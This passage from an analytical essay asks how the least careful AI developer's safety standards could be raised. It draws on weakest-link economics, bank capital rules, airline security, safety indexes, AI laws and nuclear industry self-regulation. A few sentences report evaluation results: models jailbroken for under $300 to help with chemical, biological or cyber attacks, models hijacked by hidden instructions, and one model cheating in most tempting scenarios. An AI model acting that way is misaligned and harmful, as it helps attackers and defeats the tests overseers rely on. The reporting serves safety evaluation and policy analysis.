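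The peer review now gives a temporary grade of non-compliant to any country that has not published its final rules by a set date, and it counts transition periods longer than the standard allows as deviations. But the temporary grade disappears as soon as the country publishes rules, even weak ones, and the full assessment comes later. A country can probably tolerate a poor grade, as the EU tolerated the one it received in 2014.

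### Rivals, lobbyists and elections

Bank lobbying, opposition in Congress and a change of government explain most of the American retreat, which had little to do with foreign regulators. Bowman told Congress that the new rules would give banks certainty and match capital better to actual risk, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. The campaign group Better Markets has sued, accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to shape the proposal. The Fed says the suit is premature (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

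Domestic politics mattered in Europe too. Britain's Labour government was pressing regulators to support growth, and European officials wanted to build up the EU's capital markets. A foreign delay is also a convenient excuse for a regulator under pressure from its own banks and ministers. The official statements therefore show that regulators considered a rival's delay an acceptable reason for their own, but not that it was the main reason.

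The pattern of delays is better evidence. The EU went ahead with rules on ordinary lending but delayed those on trading, which banks can more easily move to New York or Singapore. Britain delayed the rules on trading models longest, and the PRA said it wanted to align them because that business is so international. If domestic lobbying were the only cause, lending rules should have been delayed just as long, since banks also dislike holding more capital against mortgages and business loans. But the largest trading banks may be better lobbyists, so the pattern doesn't rule out lobbying as the only cause.

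Some of the loosening in Britain had another cause. In November 2026 the Bank of England announced changes that would cut major banks' capital requirements by a combined 0.5 percentage points. It said existing rules fell too heavily on banks focused on Britain (The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*).

### When the largest market is the anchor

Britain and the EU tied their trading rules mainly to what the United States did, because it has the world's largest capital markets, rather than to the weakest, median or leading jurisdiction. They probably would not have changed their timetables if a small financial centre had delayed. American regulators did not say they were waiting for anyone.

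A made-up example separates the effect of a market's size from the effect of its refusal to follow others. Three markets have 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's trading, and each starts with a standard of 8. The largest drops to 4 and stays there. Each of the others then moves to the average of its rivals' standards, weighted by size. After one round, the middle market is at 5.1 and the smallest at 5.5. If the smallest had dropped to 4 and stayed there instead, the largest would be at 6.4 and the middle one at 6.9. Size therefore affects how fast the others fall. But if the rounds continue, every market approaches 4 in both cases, because the one that dropped never adjusts to the others.

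Standards fall less if the two that follow give equal weight to their rivals' standards and to their own preferred standard of 8. Their standards then settle at about 6.3 and 6.4 when the largest market lowers its standard, and at 6.9 and 7.0 when the smallest does. The size of the market that moves first now affects the final standards as well as how fast they fall.

In the Sydney chains of command, the first player could safely choose 7 and the rest followed. With the Basel rules, the United States was in the first player's position, but it delayed and then proposed to cut requirements, and the regulators further down the chain delayed too. It is also difficult to follow a leader that keeps changing its rules. *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the PRA was struggling to keep up with the Fed's changes to the rules on trading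 models.

An AI developer with the most customers and the strongest models could have the same effect. If its rivals cite it to justify their own standards, a delay by that developer could matter more than carelessness at a small company, even if overall safety depends on the sum of every developer's efforts.

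## What could raise the standards of the least careful developer?

If the lowest effort sets everyone's safety, a careful party may benefit more from spending its next dollar on the least careful party than on itself. The economist Simon Vicary made this point in 1990. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes him as saying that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

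In one example, a rich country has 8.25 units of wealth and a poor one has 1.75. Each divides its wealth between its own consumption and a shared good such as disease control, and the smaller contribution determines how well both are protected. Without aid, the poor country contributes 1, so the rich country also contributes 1 and gets a payoff of 19. If the rich country first gives the poor one 3 units, more than a third of its own wealth, both can contribute 3, and the rich country's payoff rises to 27.

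*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares gifts of money with help in kind, where the donor pays directly for the recipient's protection. In the example, both have the same result because help in kind also frees up the poor country's own money. If the rich country provides all 3 units of the poor country's protection, the poor country stops paying for the 1 unit it used to provide and spends that money on itself.

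Lei and colleagues tested this on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. The table shows the average level of protection over the last 20 rounds. Theory predicted a level of 3 in every case.

| Starting wealth | Cash only | In kind only | Donor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.36 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

Cash worked better between near-equals, mainly because the two players matched their contributions more closely. In-kind help worked better when the gap was wide, partly because poor players who got cash kept too much of it.

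The theory assumes that the weakest party wants protection and can't afford it. That may be true of a small developer without a security team, but not of a rich one that skips tests to save time. Even if the weakest developer wants help, another developer must be willing to provide it. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, note that help in kind basically turns a weakest-link good into a summation good. Careful developers would then have the usual reason to free-ride, since each would prefer that another paid for the weakest developer's safeguards.

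Lowering the cost of care would avoid some of these problems. In *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) find that when each party knows only its own costs, everyone gains if even one party's costs tend to be lower.

### One developer that could move the others

The least careful party may also be holding back others who would take more care if it took more. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, illustrate this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening costs an airline 95 and removes a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own luggage, which is worth 100 if the other airline screens too. If the other doesn't, there is a 20% chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag. Screening is then worth only 80, because it can't save a plane that the transferred bag would destroy anyway.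 Each airline therefore screens only if the other does.

Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the model to parties that pose different risks. Their computer-network version is closer to AI, because a virus that enters through one machine can damage all of them. Suppose two computers each have a 10% chance of catching a virus and spreading it, and a third has a 50% chance. Protection costs each of the first two owners 85 but is worth only 45 to them if nobody else has it. Once the third owner has protection, it is worth 90 to each of them, so persuading the third owner is enough to persuade the other two.

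If one of the two has to pay 95 for protection instead, he waits until the other has bought it. Protection is then worth 100 to him, so he buys it too.

When each party poses the same risk to every other party, but some pose more risk than others, the riskiest parties are the most able to get the rest to raise their standards. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* uses a more general model and shows that the smallest group able to move everyone else also costs the least to persuade. For AI, this suggests concentrating on a careless developer with a capable model before spending much on several minor developers.

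A developer whose bonus for winning the race is larger than what it gains from mutual care will prefer to be careless whatever the others do, so their example won't change its behavior. Heal and Kunreuther say that a tax or some other policy would have to change the choice of such a party.

### Sharing methods and warnings

Safety methods are the easiest in-kind help to give, because a developer can share one and still use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, arranges for its members to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This probably helps the members, but they generally aren't the companies with the weakest safeguards.

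FAR.AI, a safety research group, has tried to make leading companies' methods a minimum for everyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for less than $300. FAR.AI also published a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. A less careful developer can't easily claim that such a standard is impossible to meet, though it can still object that meeting it costs too much.

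Developers share less about what they would do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they underinvest in joint preparation because each bears the cost of its own preparation while everyone shares the benefit. He proposes a public register where developers, cloud companies and governments would file advance plans stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that response. The authority in charge could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

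He would have governments count good plans in a company's favor when buying, and make companies post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Without such incentives, the least careful developer might file a vague plan or none. The register is still a proposal, and there is little evidence so far that any kind of sharing has raised the standards of a less careful developer.

### Grading in public

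The best-known public grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute hopes the grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, with a top mark of 4.3, and the institute averaged their grades.

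The table compares the scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
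| Mistral | – | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies graded both times improved, but the lowest-scoring companies made little progress. DeepSeek gained a tenth of a point, xAI lost almost half its score, and Mistral entered with a lower score than any of them. DeepSeek rose to a D in the winter edition in between, but then returned to an F. Small changes may mean nothing, since the institute has added new headings and each expert decides how to weight the evidence.

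None of the three failing companies answered the institute's survey, which may partly explain their scores. But their reluctance to answer also shows that a grade has little power over a company that doesn't care about it. Even the leaders, who do answer, have weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

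A separate index of how much companies disclose about their models is similarly discouraging. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had added new criteria and companies, which may explain much of the fall. Still, xAI and Midjourney each scored only 14 in 2025, while IBM scored 95.

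Which developer looks least careful also depends on the test. Google DeepMind came third in the safety index, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests of AI agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, which worked 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of the scenarios meant to tempt it, while GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%.

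Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes for a "race to the top", which is more likely if customers use the results. A company choosing an open model to run on its own machines has a direct interest in how easily outsiders can hijack the model, but much less interest in whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Customers may therefore reward only the kinds of safety that protect them.

### Withholding chips, customers and insurance

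Suppliers and customers could also refuse to deal with a careless developer. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, suggest that an airline association could require its members to reject transferred bags from airlines with poor security. This would punish the lax airline and keep its bags off other planes. But a developer that others cut off can still harm them, as in the Valencia experiment on exclusion.

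Governments already restrict access to chips and models, but generally not to punish poor safeguards. The United States put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025 over alleged support for China's military, which the company denies. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, several months behind the leaders. It might have been further ahead with free access to American chips, but the ban gave it no particular reason to make its models safer. A supplier that wanted better safeguards would have to make access conditional on them.

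In 2026 American officials restricted models from the two companies at the top of the safety index. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*. Officials were worried about what these models could do, and restrictions based on capability fall on the most capable developer, however careful it is compared with its rivals.

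Insurers could give careless developers a financial reason to improve by charging them higher premiums. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other people, and safeguards costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. An insurer that expected to pay for all the damage could cut the yearly premium by $50 million if the developer adopted the safeguards, which would make them worth buying. But if victims could prove who had harmed them in only 30% of cases, the cut would be $15 million, which is less than the safeguards cost.

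Heal and colleagues raise the same problem for airlines. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed considerable forensic work to identify the bag that had held it. Tracing a pathogen back to advice from a particular chatbot could be harder still. Heal and colleagues recommend combining insurance with regulation and private inspection. Insurers would hire the inspectors, and would have reason to want thorough inspections because they pay for accidents. Regulators could then focus on the riskiest firms, including those nobody would insure.

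### What the law requires, and of whom

A law can constrain a developer that doesn't care about its reputation. The table compares the main legal minimums with the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Companies anywhere that offer a model in the EU, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Makers of smaller models, unless the Commission designates them |
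| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Makers of smaller models; poorer frontier developers have lighter duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same large developers as in California | Much the same as in California |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Everyone else |

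The European rules require the most. A covered company must test its model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties also apply to open models above the threshold.

SB 53 does less to set a minimum for safety itself. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and report dangerous incidents. But the developer writes its own framework, so a careless company can comply by promising little and doing only that. The penalty for each violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

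Laws like these seem to change companies' written policies. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But its reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Many countries on FATF's grey list also improved their written rules before their practice.

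Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in France, an EU country. Its ranking is weak evidence of whether European enforcement works, because the institute stopped collecting information in early June 2026, two months before the Commission could start fining such companies.

Thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training can miss developers that catch up with less computing. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb, or about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in two and a half years. A threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models of that ability.

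The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Of the three companies with failing grades, only xAI signed it.

### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Voluntary schemes can work when members have something to lose. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each plant and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A poor grade embarrasses a company and also costs it money, because the industry's own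 insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

INPO's influence was greatest when its members and the government pushed in the same direction. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

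American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Stricter regulation and ordinary experience must explain some of this improvement, so INPO does not deserve all the credit.

The chemical industry had a similar scare in 1984, when a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggests they improved more slowly.

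In those years the scheme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties. A company with a bad record could therefore join and share the group's good reputation without changing its practices. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join.

The White House accord improves on the early Responsible Care scheme by calling for outside auditors, but it lacks most of what made INPO effective. INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they lost few customers by helping each other. They also knew that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI companies may also face a shared threat, but they compete for the same customers.

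### Could a minimum make things worse?

Careful companies might treat a legal minimum as permission to relax. Suppose a law requires a standard of at least 5 from the six developers at 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2. If only the developer at 2 raises its standard, everyone gains. If the four developers above 5 also drop to 5, the average falls from 6.2 to 5, but the lowest standard still rises from 2 to 5. Under the weaker-link formula with ρ = −1, the shared level rises slightly, from 4.8 to 5. If the law required only 4 and everyone settled there, the shared level would fall to 4.

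If developers treat a minimum standard as a maximum, the standard can still reduce misuse by attackers who switch models, but it can also make separate accidents more likely. This risk is greatest when the minimum is low. It is a reason to raise the minimum on a schedule and to let buyers and insurers reward companies that exceed it.

Helping a careless developer could also speed it up. Suppose it spends 10 on safety and 90 on capability, and a rival gives it safety tools worth 10. If it keeps its own safety budget, its total safety effort doubles. If it moves that budget to capability, its safety effort stays at 10 and its capability spending rises to 100. The students in New Zealand could attach no conditions to their gifts, but a developer could offer its tools only to companies that keep up their own safety spending. Some help, such as a warning about a new method of stealing weights,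 is also less useful for building stronger models because it mostly helps the recipient protect what it already has.

Governments may be unable to regulate some developers. A government can fine a foreign company that sells in its market, but that does little to stop people from downloading an open model from elsewhere. Pre-release requirements could still help if the developer wants to keep its customers in that market.

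Where that fails, careful countries can protect themselves, as Heal and Kunreuther believe El Al did by screening bags that other airlines passed to it. This can help their neighbours too. On Brooks's island, once one owner has walled off his whole plot, the other needs dykes on only two sides instead of three. When one country pays to fix flaws in widely used software, people elsewhere who install the fix are safer too.
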